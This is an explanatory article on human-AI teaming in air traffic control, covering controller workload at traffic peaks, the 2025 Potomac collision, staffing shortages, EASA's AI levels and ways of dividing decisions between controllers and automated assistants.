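# Human-AI teaming in traffic control: how controllers and AI assistants share decisions at peak traffic

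## What makes a traffic peak hard for the people controlling it?

Air traffic control keeps aircraft apart and traffic moving in an orderly way. Licensed controllers work in airport towers and radar centres, where they watch the traffic and instruct pilots by radio or data link. In human-AI teaming, a controller shares some of this work with an assistant, meaning an AI or other automated system that informs the controller, recommends an action or takes one itself. Railways, ports and power grids also have controllers and some of the same problems, but the richest evidence comes from aviation.

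Much of the interest in AI assistants concerns traffic peaks, when a controller has the most aircraft to handle and the least time to think about each one.

### One aircraft, from entry to exit

Air traffic services divide the sky into sectors, blocks of airspace with side boundaries, a floor and a ceiling. Two controllers usually work a busy sector together. In Europe, the executive controller usually talks to the pilots and instructs them, while the planner coordinates with the neighbouring sectors (Hunger, Böhm and colleagues, 2025, *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency*). *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working*, by Böhm, Meier and colleagues, reports that one person takes both roles only when traffic is low, for instance at night. Researchers have begun to try this at higher loads with software support.

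An airliner might need 12 minutes to cross such a sector. Some minutes before it arrives, the planner sees its route and the altitude at which the previous sector's controllers propose to hand it over. The planner compares these with the other traffic due at that time, then accepts the altitude or asks for a different one. When the pilot calls on the sector's frequency, the executive answers and matches the voice to a symbol on the radar display.

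When the pilot wants to climb, the executive looks for any aircraft that the climb would bring too near, gives the instruction, listens to the pilot read it back, enters the new altitude in the system, and checks a minute later that the aircraft is climbing. Meanwhile, the planner settles the exit altitude with the next sector. Near the boundary, the executive tells the pilot to change frequency, and the next sector takes over the flight. *Cost-Effectiveness of the "Digital Air Traffic Controller"* (Engel, Jung and Wozny, 2025) similarly divides handling a flight into receiving it on the frequency, changing its level, and sending it on.

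Separation is the minimum distance that controllers must keep between aircraft. In radar-controlled cruising airspace, it is typically either 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation, meaning the aircraft are still far enough apart but are expected to get too close unless someone acts. Hunger and colleagues give a horizon of 2 to 20 minutes for detecting conflicts. Two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each close 15 nautical miles every minute, so when a controller spots a conflict 2 minutes ahead, they are still about 35 nautical miles apart, which can look like plenty of room on a radar display. Some predicted conflicts resolve without intervention because the wind differs from the forecast or an aircraft climbs faster than expected, but the controller still has to monitor them.

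Every sector has a declared capacity, the maximum number of aircraft it may accept per hour. Engel and colleagues use 60 flights an hour as their example. When the forecast exceeds the limit, managers can split the sector and assign another pair of controllers to the new half, if a pair is available. Otherwise they hold flights on the ground until there is room, delaying passengers to keep the controllers' workload manageable. After a split, each half still takes more than half the original work, because aircraft cross a smaller sector in less time and each extra boundary adds a handover.

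### Forty aircraft an hour, then fifty

An invented example shows how quickly a controller's spare time shrinks as traffic rises. If 40 aircraft enter a sector each hour and each stays 12 minutes, the sector holds 8 aircraft on average (40 × 12 ÷ 60). If each aircraft needs 60 seconds of radio calls, data entry and checking from the executive controller, the controller is busy for 40 minutes of the hour, or 67% of the time. At 50 aircraft an hour, the sector holds 10 on average and the controller is busy 83% of the time.

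A conventional threshold for overload in the capacity models of EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates air traffic flow across Europe, is about 70% of an hour, or 42 minutes of countable tasks. The sector in the example is just below this threshold at 40 aircraft, reaches it at 42 and far exceeds it at 50. Controllers use the other 30% of the hour to scan the display, think a few minutes ahead and talk to the planner. This is how they find conflicts, but little of this work shows up in a count of tasks.

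Another reason to keep controllers well below full occupancy is that pilots' calls come in bunches. In the simplest model of a queue, where tasks arrive at random and vary in length around an average, the mean wait before a task gets attention is u/(1 − u) average task lengths, where u is the share of time the controller is busy. That is 2 task lengths at 67% and 5 at 83%. If tasks average 15 seconds, this increase of a quarter in traffic raises the average wait from 30 seconds to 75, long enough for a jet at 450 knots to cover more than 9 nautical miles. Real controllers do better than this model because they handle urgent tasks first, but other tasks then wait longer.

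The number of aircraft is also an incomplete measure of how hard they are to handle. Eight aircraft make 28 pairs that could conflict, and ten make 45. Most pairs are never near each other, and how many are depends on the traffic. Forty aircraft in level flight along parallel routes may need almost no intervention, while forty that climb and descend through one another at different speeds around a thunderstorm need much more. If 10 of the 40 aircraft in the earlier example each need an extra 45 seconds because of conflicts, the executive is busy for 47.5 minutes, or 79% of the hour, without a single additional flight. Attempts to predict workload therefore also consider factors such as how often aircraft will come close to one another and how tightly they cluster. Even then, a figure from one sector may not apply to another. The National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997), a US review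 of human factors in air traffic control, held that any thorough study of workload has to treat different kinds of sector and control work separately.

### Measuring what the controller has left

The time a controller spends busy is only a proxy for workload, which is the demand that tasks place on a person relative to that person's capacity. The same 40 minutes of work may be comfortable for a veteran and close to the limit for someone newly qualified on the sector. Researchers mostly assess workload by asking the controllers themselves.

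One way to measure workload is instantaneous self-assessment. Every few minutes a prompt appears, and the controller presses one of five buttons, from under-used to overloaded. The method is quick and shows how workload rises and falls during a run, and Hunger and colleagues used it in their simulation. But responding to the prompt adds another task, and the prompt is easiest to ignore when the controller is busiest, which is when researchers most need an answer. A missing answer might mean that the controller was overloaded or just that they were speaking when the prompt appeared.

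Controllers complete the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) after the run instead, so it doesn't interrupt their work. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and researchers usually combine the six ratings into one score. But the ratings rely on memory, and a single score for a 40-minute run can hide 3 very bad minutes, which is a serious defect for research on peaks.

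Hunger and colleagues take their account of situation awareness from the engineer Mica Endsley, who distinguished three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means for one's goals, and projecting what will happen next. For a controller, seeing two aircraft symbols is the first level, knowing that one aircraft is about to climb through the other's altitude is the second, and knowing that they will meet in four minutes is the third.

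Experimenters can test controllers' awareness of the traffic with freeze probes. They stop the simulation without warning, blank the displays and ask where each aircraft was, what it was doing and which pair would have conflicted next. The answers can be scored against the truth, which makes this the most objective of the measures. However, it can't be used on live traffic, and the questions test memory, whereas a good controller may deliberately not memorise an altitude that is always on the screen. Questionnaires after the run avoid the interruption but have a worse problem, because a controller who never noticed an aircraft cannot report having missed it.

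Safety matters most, but collisions are far too rare to count in a simulation. Researchers count losses of separation instead, and they treat workload and situation awareness as contributors to the risk.

### How controllers stretch, and where the stretch ends

The time a controller spends on each aircraft varies with workload, although the example has so far fixed it at 60 seconds. In *Regulation of Working Methods as a Function of Work-Load* (1978), the French ergonomist Jean-Claude Sperandio argued that, for a given controller and task, some working methods take less effort than others, and that controllers use these methods more and more as demand rises. They also relax quality standards that they had set for themselves. These changes in method affect workload in turn, creating a feedback loop that controllers use to delay overload and avoid reaching it abruptly.

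With four aircraft on the display, a controller might give one a direct route, let another climb without a pause and fine-tune the speed of a third. Each of these saves fuel, but the controller has to work it out and monitor it. With ten aircraft, the same controller is more likely to keep everyone on standard routes and stop a climb early at a level that is certainly free. Flights are less efficient, but separation is maintained, and the time the controller spends on each aircraft may fall from 60 seconds to perhaps 45. At 50 aircraft an hour, that would reduce the share of time the controller is busy from 83% to 63%.

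This makes load hard to measure. A controller who has already given up every refinement in their working method may still report a moderate load and show no loss of separation, while having much less spare capacity than an hour earlier. Sperandio sensibly suggested using changes in working method as an indirect measure of load, since controllers switch methods before anything has gone wrong.

Once no easier method remains, controllers fall behind. They react instead of planning, and deal with aircraft in the order in which the pilots call. Pilots who get no answer call again, which fills the frequency further. Projection tends to suffer first, because it is the level of awareness that most needs undisturbed thought. Controllers call the end state "losing the picture", when they can still see all the symbols on the screen but no longer know how they fit together. Asking for help is hard in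 this state because it also takes time and attention.

### The Washington collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner on approach to Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, listed the placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach first among the causes. It also listed high workload in the control tower, which its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), documents almost minute by minute.

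A single controller was handling both the airliners using the runways and the helicopters passing through, two positions that the tower could staff separately. In the 20 minutes before the collision, this controller had between 7 and 12 aircraft at a time. About 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, with five helicopters and five airplanes, the controller felt "a little overwhelmed" and thought about asking for a second person to take the helicopters. Then a helicopter left the area, the load seemed manageable, and the controller didn't ask. About 90 seconds before the collision, the controller was handling 12 aircraft. There were 29 radio transmissions in the final 2 minutes, about one every 4 seconds.

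The NTSB concluded that combining the positions had raised the controller's workload and harmed both performance and situation awareness. It calculated that with separate staffing, one controller would have had seven airplanes at that 90-second mark and another would have had the five helicopters. The helicopter crew "might have" then received a more timely and effective warning about the airliner, according to the investigators.

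The tower was below its staffing target that evening, but the NTSB found enough controllers on duty to open both positions. The positions stayed combined because nobody decided to separate them, and the local procedures gave no guidance on when a controller should ask for relief. An assistant controller, whose duties included watching for traffic conflicts, was writing down helicopter details when the conflict alert sounded. The supervisor, who could have separated the positions, told investigators there had been no need because only one helicopter at a time had been present, which the count of five helicopters contradicts.

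Some of the tower's controllers defended the combined position. They felt that not having to coordinate with a colleague gave them better awareness and less work. The NTSB still judged that the traffic that night called for two people, and the numbers support that judgment. But the controllers had a point, because sharing work with any partner, human or automated, creates some new work.

### The quiet after the peak

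The lull in Washington shows one way falling traffic can be dangerous. It removed the reason to ask for help just before the load came back. The controller would have requested the split if two more helicopters had turned up, so the decision depended on a count that could change faster than anyone could open a new position.

Fatigue and the relief that follows a peak also make the work harder. After an intense half hour, people relax and may stop scanning while a few aircraft still need it. Managers may also merge sectors or send a colleague on a break at this point. Böhm and colleagues cite research linking errors to too little load as well as too much. Long periods on duty can also reduce alertness. The NTSB pointed to a 1989 simulation by Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone in which people who had been monitoring for more than 90 minutes took longer to notice complex events, such as two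 aircraft at the same altitude on the same path. The supervisor in Washington had been in that role for over 2 hours and had worked more than 4 hours in total, including earlier duties. The investigators thought reduced alertness was likely.

Risk does not fall in step with the number of aircraft, but this does not establish that the minutes after a peak are more dangerous than the peak itself. Sectors spend far more hours in light and moderate traffic than in heavy traffic, so a raw count of errors in quiet periods proves little unless it is divided by the time spent in them.

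### Too few controllers, and the price of delay

Opening another sector makes a traffic peak easier to manage, but many air traffic services cannot always do so. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had about 11,000 fully certified controllers in April 2026 against a target of 12,563, with another 4,000 people in training, according to its *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026–2028*. The gap is therefore around 1,600, but it would be about 3,600 under the previous year's target of 14,633, which AIN reported in *FAA Cuts 2,000 from Certified Controller Goal in 2026 Plan* (2026). The FAA lowered the target after revising its estimate of how much of a controller's time is available for operational work. The controllers' union disputes the new model and complains that it had no part in the plan, according to the magazine FLYING.

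The FAA's analysis suggests that headcount is only part of the problem. Its controllers spend about 4 hours of an 8-hour shift controlling traffic, and the agency believes that better scheduling could raise this to more than 5, enough to meet its targets. Until then, it wrote, it can cut traffic, order overtime or do both. It has relied on overtime, at levels from 2023 to 2025 that it admits "far exceed any reasonable use".

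Engel and colleagues put the number of controllers in Europe at around 17,100, and Böhm and colleagues put the shortfall at about 700. That is only about 4%, but shortages cause problems where and when traffic peaks. En-route delays cost airlines about €1.9 billion in 2022, and Engel and colleagues attribute roughly €900 million of a year's delay costs to limits on controller capacity and staffing.

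Delays have since been falling, even as traffic grows. Summer 2026 was Europe's busiest on record, with 35,959 flights a day (Euronews, *Europe saw record number of summer flights despite Middle East war*, 2026). In the week of 29 June to 5 July, EUROCONTROL's *Flash Briefing 2026* (2026) recorded an average flow-management delay of 3.37 minutes per flight, 39% less than a year before. Restrictions still delayed 21% of that week's flights, and en-route delay accounted for 2.73 minutes of the average. The European Union's target for average en-route delay is 0.9 minutes, which Magyar Nemzet's *Kétsebességes pályán az európai légiforgalom* (2026), a Hungarian newspaper report on EUROCONTROL's 2025 results, described as still distant.

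Canada's experience suggests that staffing changes, and not only new technology, can help. Nav Canada, which runs the country's air traffic control, was about 170 controllers short in November 2026, with just over 2,100 on staff. Yet its chief executive said in CityNews' *Air traffic controller shortage persists* (2026) that delays from staffing constraints and airspace bottlenecks had fallen by 85% from mid-2025 to the following summer. The company had rehired more than 50 retired controllers, paid incentives for high-demand shifts and stopped staff from taking accumulated time off at peak times.

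Measures like these add capacity by using more of people's time, which is limited. That makes software attractive. But when the FAA launched an AI system in 2026 to reduce congestion before it reaches controllers, the retired controller Dave Riley called it "another tool in the toolbox" in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, and doubted that it would do much about the staffing shortage.

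## When is an AI assistant a teammate and not just a tool?

Dave Riley's word, "tool", belongs to one side of an old dispute. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, traces the dispute to two texts. J. C. R. Licklider proposed in 1960 that people and computers work as partners. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed instead that computers extend the abilities of a person who stays in charge.

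Controllers can judge a tool by its output alone, but with a teammate they also depend on how well the two coordinate their work. At peak traffic, this coordination takes time that controllers also need to manage aircraft.

### What a planner does for an executive

In a human pair working a busy sector, the executive controller might be talking to a pilot when a controller in the neighbouring sector offers another aircraft at 35,000 feet. The planner sees that the executive is about to clear a different aircraft to climb through that altitude, so she asks for 33,000 feet instead and marks the change on the screen. He glances at it and nods. A minute later he asks her to ring the next sector, and she stops what she is doing to make the call.

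The two share a goal and can predict each other. She covers for him while he is busy, he redirects her when something more urgent comes up, and they use the nod to confirm that they understand the situation the same way.

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, set out four requirements for joint work of this kind:

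- **A Basic Compact.** This is a largely tacit agreement to work together. It can oblige people to set aside short-term goals of their own for the sake of the common one, and to give a signal before they drop out.
- **Mutual predictability.** Each member plans around what the others are likely to do.
- **Mutual directability.** Each can change what another is doing when priorities shift.
- **Common ground.** These are the shared knowledge and assumptions that allow a short message, or a nod, to carry its full meaning.

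A shared screen is not enough to establish common ground. Klein and colleagues watched an Army exercise in which an important change appeared on a large display for the whole staff. The brigade commander still called one staff member to make sure he had noticed, because the display didn't show who had looked at it. Controllers have the same problem on the radio, so they have pilots read instructions back.

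The ten challenges apply these requirements to software. Among other things, a software team player would have to show its status and intentions, notice signals such as a colleague's pauses or quickening pace, help negotiate goals, and help limit the effort of coordination. Washington's controllers had that effort in mind when they defended the combined position. Some of the demands also conflict. Software that adapts to its operator may fit the work better, but it is harder for the operator to predict.

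In 2004, Klein and colleagues saw no existing or foreseeable automation that could fully enter into the kind of agreement people make when they work as a team. They thought software might eventually join a team as a novice or a young child can. Language models can now state a plan and take a correction in ordinary words, which removes one obstacle.

But teamwork takes more than conversation. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US review with a military focus, describes an experiment in which teams of two humans and a program controlled a remotely piloted aircraft. The program exchanged messages with its human teammates in restricted English but did not anticipate what they would need to know, so they had to ask, which delayed the team's work on its targets. The humans came to match the program's behaviour, and coordination eventually broke down across the whole team. The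 same research also found that a program that modelled good coordination could subtly coach the others.

### Interdependence as the test

The National Academies review sets a looser standard than Klein and colleagues. Under that standard, an AI system can belong to a team if it takes on a role and responsibilities and works interdependently with the other members. A map or a helmet is not a teammate, even if a soldier relies on it heavily. People who each report to an officer and receive orders separately are not a team either. The review also calls for some overlap between roles in long-lasting teams, so that members can back each other up.

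Software can be a teammate without resembling a person. The National Academies committee thought that teams of humans and animals might be a better model than all-human teams, since a search dog has a real role in a rescue without searching as a human would. An AI teammate can also rank below the humans it works with. The committee found general agreement among researchers that the human should be in charge, partly because people carry the legal and moral responsibility and partly because they perform better when engaged.

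*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) describes several forms of interdependence, drawn from the psychology of human teams. In pooled work, members contribute separately to one result. In sequential work, one member must act before the next can. In reciprocal work, two members pass work back and forth, as an executive and a planner do. In intensive work, all members interact at once.

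Hughes and Habli sorted 53 experimental papers by features like these and found five distinct kinds of human-AI team. They questioned whether findings from one kind apply to another. They had already excluded 111 of 252 papers for using "human-AI teaming" to mean only the performance of a system containing a human and an AI. They also criticized the leading definitions for not helping anyone tell a teammate from a tool.

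Air traffic researchers add to the confusion about what "teaming" means. In *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, Pham, Ali and colleagues use "teaming" for arrangements with fixed roles and prefer "hybrid" where the roles shift. Hughes and Habli, however, quote a definition of teaming that includes shifting roles.

### EASA's levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts aviation AI into three levels in Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI (2024), which gives developers non-binding guidance. Level 1 is assistance to humans, Level 2 is human-AI teaming and Level 3 is advanced automation. Each level has two sublevels.

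| Level | Name | What the system does | Authority of the human user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | Supports the gathering and analysis of information | Full |
| 1B | Human assistance | Supports decision-making | Full |
| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | Acts automatically, with decisions under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | Decides and acts automatically under the user's supervision | Partial |
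| 3A | Safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically, while the user can override it upon an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically without a user | Not applicable |

Authority here means the ability to make decisions without the other member's approval. At both 2A and 2B, the user must be able to intervene in everything the system does. At 2A the user can also cross-check every decision, while a 2B system makes some decisions in what EASA calls "relative independence".

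EASA distinguishes two sublevels, cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). In cooperation, the system helps users achieve their own goal, follows a division of tasks that its designers set in advance, and reports what it has done. It doesn't need to share the user's awareness of the situation, and communication is not essential. In collaboration, the human and the system work towards a shared goal. They share situation awareness, communicate, and can change their strategy and division of tasks in real time. EASA uses the term "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading, but notes that a machine strictly has only a "situation representation".

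An AI assistant might be able to hand aircraft over to the next frequency and issue routine climbs. EASA would call this full range of tasks the allocation scheme, which is fixed at both sublevels, 2A and 2B. The sublevels differ in their allocation pattern, meaning the tasks the system has at a given moment. A 2A system might always do the handovers and leave the climbs to the controller. A 2B system might start with the handovers and, once it has agreed this with the controller, take on climbs as the frequency gets busier.

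Level 2A barely counts as teaming by the standards of Klein and colleagues. The human directs the system and can predict it, but the system doesn't have to be able to direct or predict the human. Level 2B comes much closer, although its shifting pattern of tasks is the kind of adaptation that makes software harder to predict.

EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the guidance in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent, and covers more techniques, including reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). A paper that EASA prepared for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026 also lists a Level 0, for AI that processes information in the background without interacting with a user. The paper calls Level 2 "human-AI cooperation or collaboration", not teaming. According to mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is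 an Algorithm* (2026), the proposal reserves "human-AI teaming" for 2B, which would be an improvement. The post also describes two forms of oversight for Level 3: remote oversight, where a person steps in after an alert, and delegated oversight, where a separate system replaces the human monitor.

### A conflict alarm

A conflict alarm compares the predicted paths of aircraft and sounds when two are about to come too close. It serves the controller's goal only because its designers built it to, and it can't weigh that goal against another. It provides a kind of back-up, since it may catch a conflict the controller has missed. A controller can learn roughly when it will sound.

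The alarm can't predict the controller's actions in return, so it may sound even if she has already planned a turn that solves the problem. Klein and colleagues noted that a rigid threshold tends to trigger a warning too early or too late because it ignores the context. The alarm also doesn't establish common ground, because it can't check whether anyone has understood the warning, the way the brigade commander did with his call. The controller can only silence it or change its settings.

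A conflict alarm is a useful tool. EASA assigns AI levels only to systems that contain machine learning, so an alarm with hand-written rules has none. An alarm that used a learned model to predict the conflict would be at level 1A.

### A recommender that waits for approval

*A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) describes the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, which recommends to tower controllers the order in which arrivals and departures should use a single runway. It puts each aircraft's number in the sequence on the electronic strip that represents the flight on the controller's screen. For example, if a departure is second and the arrival behind it speeds up, making the gap too short, the assistant moves the arrival to second place. The controller can call up the reason for the change.

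The controller can follow the suggested order or choose another, so the recommender meets the requirement of directability. Its explanations help make it predictable. The work is sequential, because the recommender suggests an order and the controller then acts.

Common ground is the weak point, and Kirwan and colleagues found several ways to lose it when they worked through scenarios with the design team. When a controller chose a different order, the assistant had to adapt to it. When a flying school's aircraft turned up unannounced, they did not enter the sequence automatically. If the connection to the display failed, the old sequence would stay on the screen without any notice to the controller. This failure breaks the rule in the Basic Compact that nobody drops out without a signal. In an early trial, some participants also missed the arrows that marked a change of sequence.

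A recommender gives less back-up than it appears to. It can find a solution the controller has overlooked, but the solution won't be used if she is too busy to look at it.

The system's level depends on what happens after the controller's approval. If she gives the instruction herself, the system is at 1B. If the system sends the instruction to the aircraft when she clicks, it fits EASA's description of 2A, which includes automatic action on a human decision. The boundary isn't entirely clear, because another note in the same paper allows some automatic action at Level 1. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt.

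### A system that controls some of the aircraft

A system that separates and instructs some of a sector's aircraft on its own looks most like a colleague. It takes work off the controller without waiting for a response, so it gives more back-up than an alarm or a system that only recommends actions. Whether the controller and the system form a team depends largely on which aircraft the system handles.

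Suppose a sector holds ten aircraft, with the system handling four and the controller six. Of the 45 possible pairs, 6 involve only the system's aircraft and 15 only the controller's. The other 24, more than half, include one aircraft from each. When the aircraft in one of these mixed pairs come near each other, the controller needs to know the system's planned actions, and the system needs data on the controller's intentions. This work is reciprocal and requires everything on Klein and colleagues' list.

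Designers can avoid most of the coordination between controller and system by giving the system only aircraft whose routes stay well clear of the rest. The two then work almost separately. Such a system has more autonomy than one that only recommends actions, but it may be less of a teammate. That could help at peak traffic, when coordination takes time and attention that controllers need elsewhere.

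An AI assistant in traffic control could fall into any of EASA's three higher categories that involve a human user. It is in category 2A if designers fix its share of the work in advance and the controller can check each decision. It is in 2B if the controller and the assistant pass aircraft back and forth as traffic changes, based on a shared understanding of the situation. It is in 3A if the controller steps in only when alerted.

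However, a level describes what a system can do, and it stays the same throughout a shift. A controller handling 50 aircraft an hour, like the executive in the earlier example, may have the authority to intervene but not enough time to do so. In that case, a 2B system works in practice like a 3A system. EASA's levels don't include a measure of available time, but a NATO working group cited by the National Academies listed time to engage with the system as one of the conditions of meaningful human control, along with freedom of choice and enough understanding of the situation.

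### The case against the word

Some researchers would drop the word "teammate". In a 2021 passage quoted by the National Academies, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman asked whether designers could deliver a perfect teammate or whether users would end up "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers words such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves people and that people remain in control. The National Academies committee notes that Klein, Woods and Feltovich made similar points in 2005, a year after helping to write the ten challenges. Oren Etzioni, an emeritus professor at the University of Washington, objected in *Can AI Make the Team*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, that calling AI a partner makes it seem human.

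In a control room, much of the objection's force comes from responsibility. A planner who misses a conflict has to answer for it and may lose a licence, but software can't be penalised, so the people around it take the blame when it fails. The other danger is over-trust, because a controller who thinks of an assistant as a capable colleague may check its work less than its reliability warrants. This is plausible, but researchers have not yet shown how much the word "teammate" contributes. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of the labels "teammate", "support" and "tool", argues that use of "teammate" has outpaced the evidence.

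In reply, the National Academies committee argued that the word "teammate" implies interdependence, not personhood. It rejected the assumption that teammates must be equal in ability, responsibility or authority. It also saw a practical benefit, because more capable systems need more coordination and designers can draw on decades of research on human teams. The committee agreed with the critics on several points, including that humanlike features are misleading and that the AI of 2022 fell substantially short of what a teammate must do.

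Shneiderman is mainly concerned with how the word "teammate" affects users, while the committee is more interested in how it helps designers. A developer could use the ten challenges as a specification and still sell the product to controllers as a sequencing aid, which would keep most of the benefit and avoid much of the risk. The debate continues, and *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025) collects a set of essays on it.

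### What developers think they are building

In *Human-AI Teaming*, Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues (2025) describe a workshop on this question with 20 practitioners from JARVIS, a European project developing digital assistants for cockpits, air traffic control and airports. The researchers, from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and its German counterpart, then compared the participants' concerns with the research needs in the National Academies' review.

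One study of practitioners concluded that current levels of automation are insufficient for effective teaming between humans and AI. The practitioners described their own products as "a clever tool delivering information" and saw several steps between these and a teammate. One asked, "Do we want an AI teammate or do we want a smart system?" Their most frequent concern was how to design the system around its user (15 mentions), followed by trust (11). Nobody raised team effectiveness or team processes, which are important topics in the National Academies' review.

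The evidence is thin. The session lasted 25 minutes, and part of it was a contest to collect the most challenges, so the counts are only a rough guide to what matters. Nobody measured how well any of the assistants worked with a controller. Still, developers have little reason to undersell their own work, so their description of it is fairly credible.

Sharing tasks came up only four times, always in connection with changing the division of work during operations. The practitioners suggested that an operator might delegate a task with a simple command, or that the assistant might offer help when data showed a high workload, which the operator could accept or decline. In both cases, they thought delegating would make sense only if it was almost effortless.

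## How can decisions be divided between controller and assistant?

How much effort delegating takes depends on what the controller hands over. It might be one step of a decision, such as finding a solution to a conflict, or every decision about a particular aircraft or about all the traffic in part of the airspace. Engineers have classified such arrangements since the 1970s, mostly by how much of the work the machine does.

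### One conflict on two scales

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale for dividing decisions between people and computers in 1978, in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. Its ten levels run from fully manual to fully automatic, and *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) lists them in full.

Suppose two aircraft at 35,000 feet are on crossing routes and will pass 3 nautical miles apart in eight minutes, when the minimum is 5. One solution is to descend one of them to 34,000 feet. At each level, the computer's part in this is different:

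| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | Lists all the possible solutions |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one, the descent |
| 5 | Sends the instruction to descend if the controller approves |
| 6 | Sends it after a set time unless the controller vetoes it |
| 7 | Sends it, then always informs the controller |
| 8 | Sends it, and informs the controller only if she asks |
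| 9 | Sends it, and informs the controller only if the computer decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the controller |

At level 5, consent mode, the assistant acts only if the controller approves. At level 6, veto mode, the assistant announces an action and carries it out unless the controller stops it.

The ten levels mostly concern choosing and acting, but someone or something also has to find the conflict. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided the work into four stages that designers can automate to different degrees. In the example, radar and flight plans supply the positions and routes (gathering information). Software projects the two paths and finds that they pass too close (analysing it). Someone then picks the descent (choosing) and transmits it to the pilot (acting). A conflict alarm automates most of the first two stages and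 none of the last two.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) planned a digital controller using a later aviation version of the four stages, with levels of automation up to 5 for gathering and for analysing, 6 for choosing and 8 for acting. In *The Automation Evolves*, Gerdes, Jameel and colleagues worked through this version with former controllers and found that current systems already automate much of the gathering and analysing, but little of the choosing and acting. In their plan, conflict detection has the top rating from the start, while conflict resolution rises from level 2 to level 4 for both choosing and acting.

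A rating of 4 for acting still counts as "high-level support", one step below automation, but the same plan no longer requires the human to approve every solution. A controller could not tell from the ratings alone whether to expect a request for approval.

### What the scales leave out

The main criticism of such scales is that they leave out the coordination needed when people and machines split the work. De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024), in *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, argue that dividing a decision into steps puts the human and the computer in series, so that each has to wait for the other. If the computer proposes a descent to resolve a conflict, the controller has to check it. She may repeat the whole analysis, which can take longer than solving the conflict herself. The paper compares this to supervising a trainee. A higher level of automation may therefore save her much less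 work than it seems to.

They propose instead that the controller and the computer work in parallel, each in full control of different flights. They tried this in a 95-minute simulation of 104 flights with six controllers from EUROCONTROL's centre in Maastricht, which handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. The controllers could delegate any flight to a simple automated system and take it back at any time.

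On average, the controllers kept flights under their own control for only 23% of the flight time, but they issued 51% of all instructions. They often took a flight back briefly, gave it a shorter route and delegated it again. Of the flights that changed hands, 43% spent less than a minute with the controller. The controllers were again doing the serial work that the system's designers had wanted to avoid. De Rooij and colleagues attribute this partly to the automation's limits. It could change altitudes but not routes, and the controllers had to solve every conflict between one of their flights and one of the computer's.

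This criticism is a good reason not to predict workload from a level, but the levels are still useful as descriptions, because designers need a way to specify how much of a task the machine performs. Rating each task separately, as Gerdes and colleagues did, also shows where a controller's work will change. Even *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025), the thesis that grew out of this research, concludes that combining the two approaches may produce the best teamwork. Maastricht plans a similar combination, in which a computer controls the routine flights and supports the human on the complex ones.

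### Starting, stopping and carrying out

A level also merges three questions that designers can answer separately: who starts an action, who can stop it, and who carries it out.

| Arrangement | Who starts the action | How the controller stops it | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Assistant | By doing nothing | Controller |
| Consent mode | Assistant | By declining or doing nothing | Assistant |
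| Veto mode | Assistant | By objecting in time | Assistant |
| Delegated aircraft | Assistant | By taking the aircraft back | Assistant |
| Direct order | Controller | By cancelling the order | Assistant |

The assistant both starts and carries out the action in consent mode, in veto mode and when an aircraft is delegated to it. The three arrangements differ in what the controller has to do to prevent the action, and therefore in what happens when she does nothing.

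*Importance of Delegation and Redelegation in Human-Autonomy-Teamed Air Traffic Control* (Hunger and Theis, 2025) describes four ways to transfer an aircraft between a human controller and a digital controller. The human can delegate an aircraft, or cancel the delegation and get the aircraft back at once. The digital controller can return an aircraft, giving the reason, or request one, which the human has to approve. Seven German controllers tried a prototype in a workshop. All seven wanted to be able to cancel a delegation without needing any information first, and six thought the system should request every flight it could handle. Some felt that even two clicks might be too many for a delegation.

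### Consent and veto when time is short

In consent mode, the controller has to attend to every proposal, including correct ones. Böhm and colleagues measured this demand with four controllers and six other air traffic experts, who handled requests from a digital controller on two prototype displays. Settling one request took about 19 seconds on average. The participants then looked for what had changed in the traffic picture and found it in only about two thirds of cases.

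The traffic in this test was a still image and nobody else was calling, so a busy controller might well need longer than 19 seconds. At 50 aircraft an hour, the executive in the earlier example has 10 minutes of the hour left, and about 30 requests would use all of it even at 19 seconds each. But approving a solution replaces the work of finding one. If a conflict takes 45 seconds to solve by hand, consent mode saves 26 seconds, provided the controller doesn't redo the analysis.

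In veto mode, the assistant announces an action and carries it out unless the controller objects. To decide whether to object, she has to read the announcement and compare it with her own plan, which is most of the work of approving it. If she checks every announcement, veto mode saves her little more than a click each time. It greatly reduces her work only on the announcements she doesn't check.

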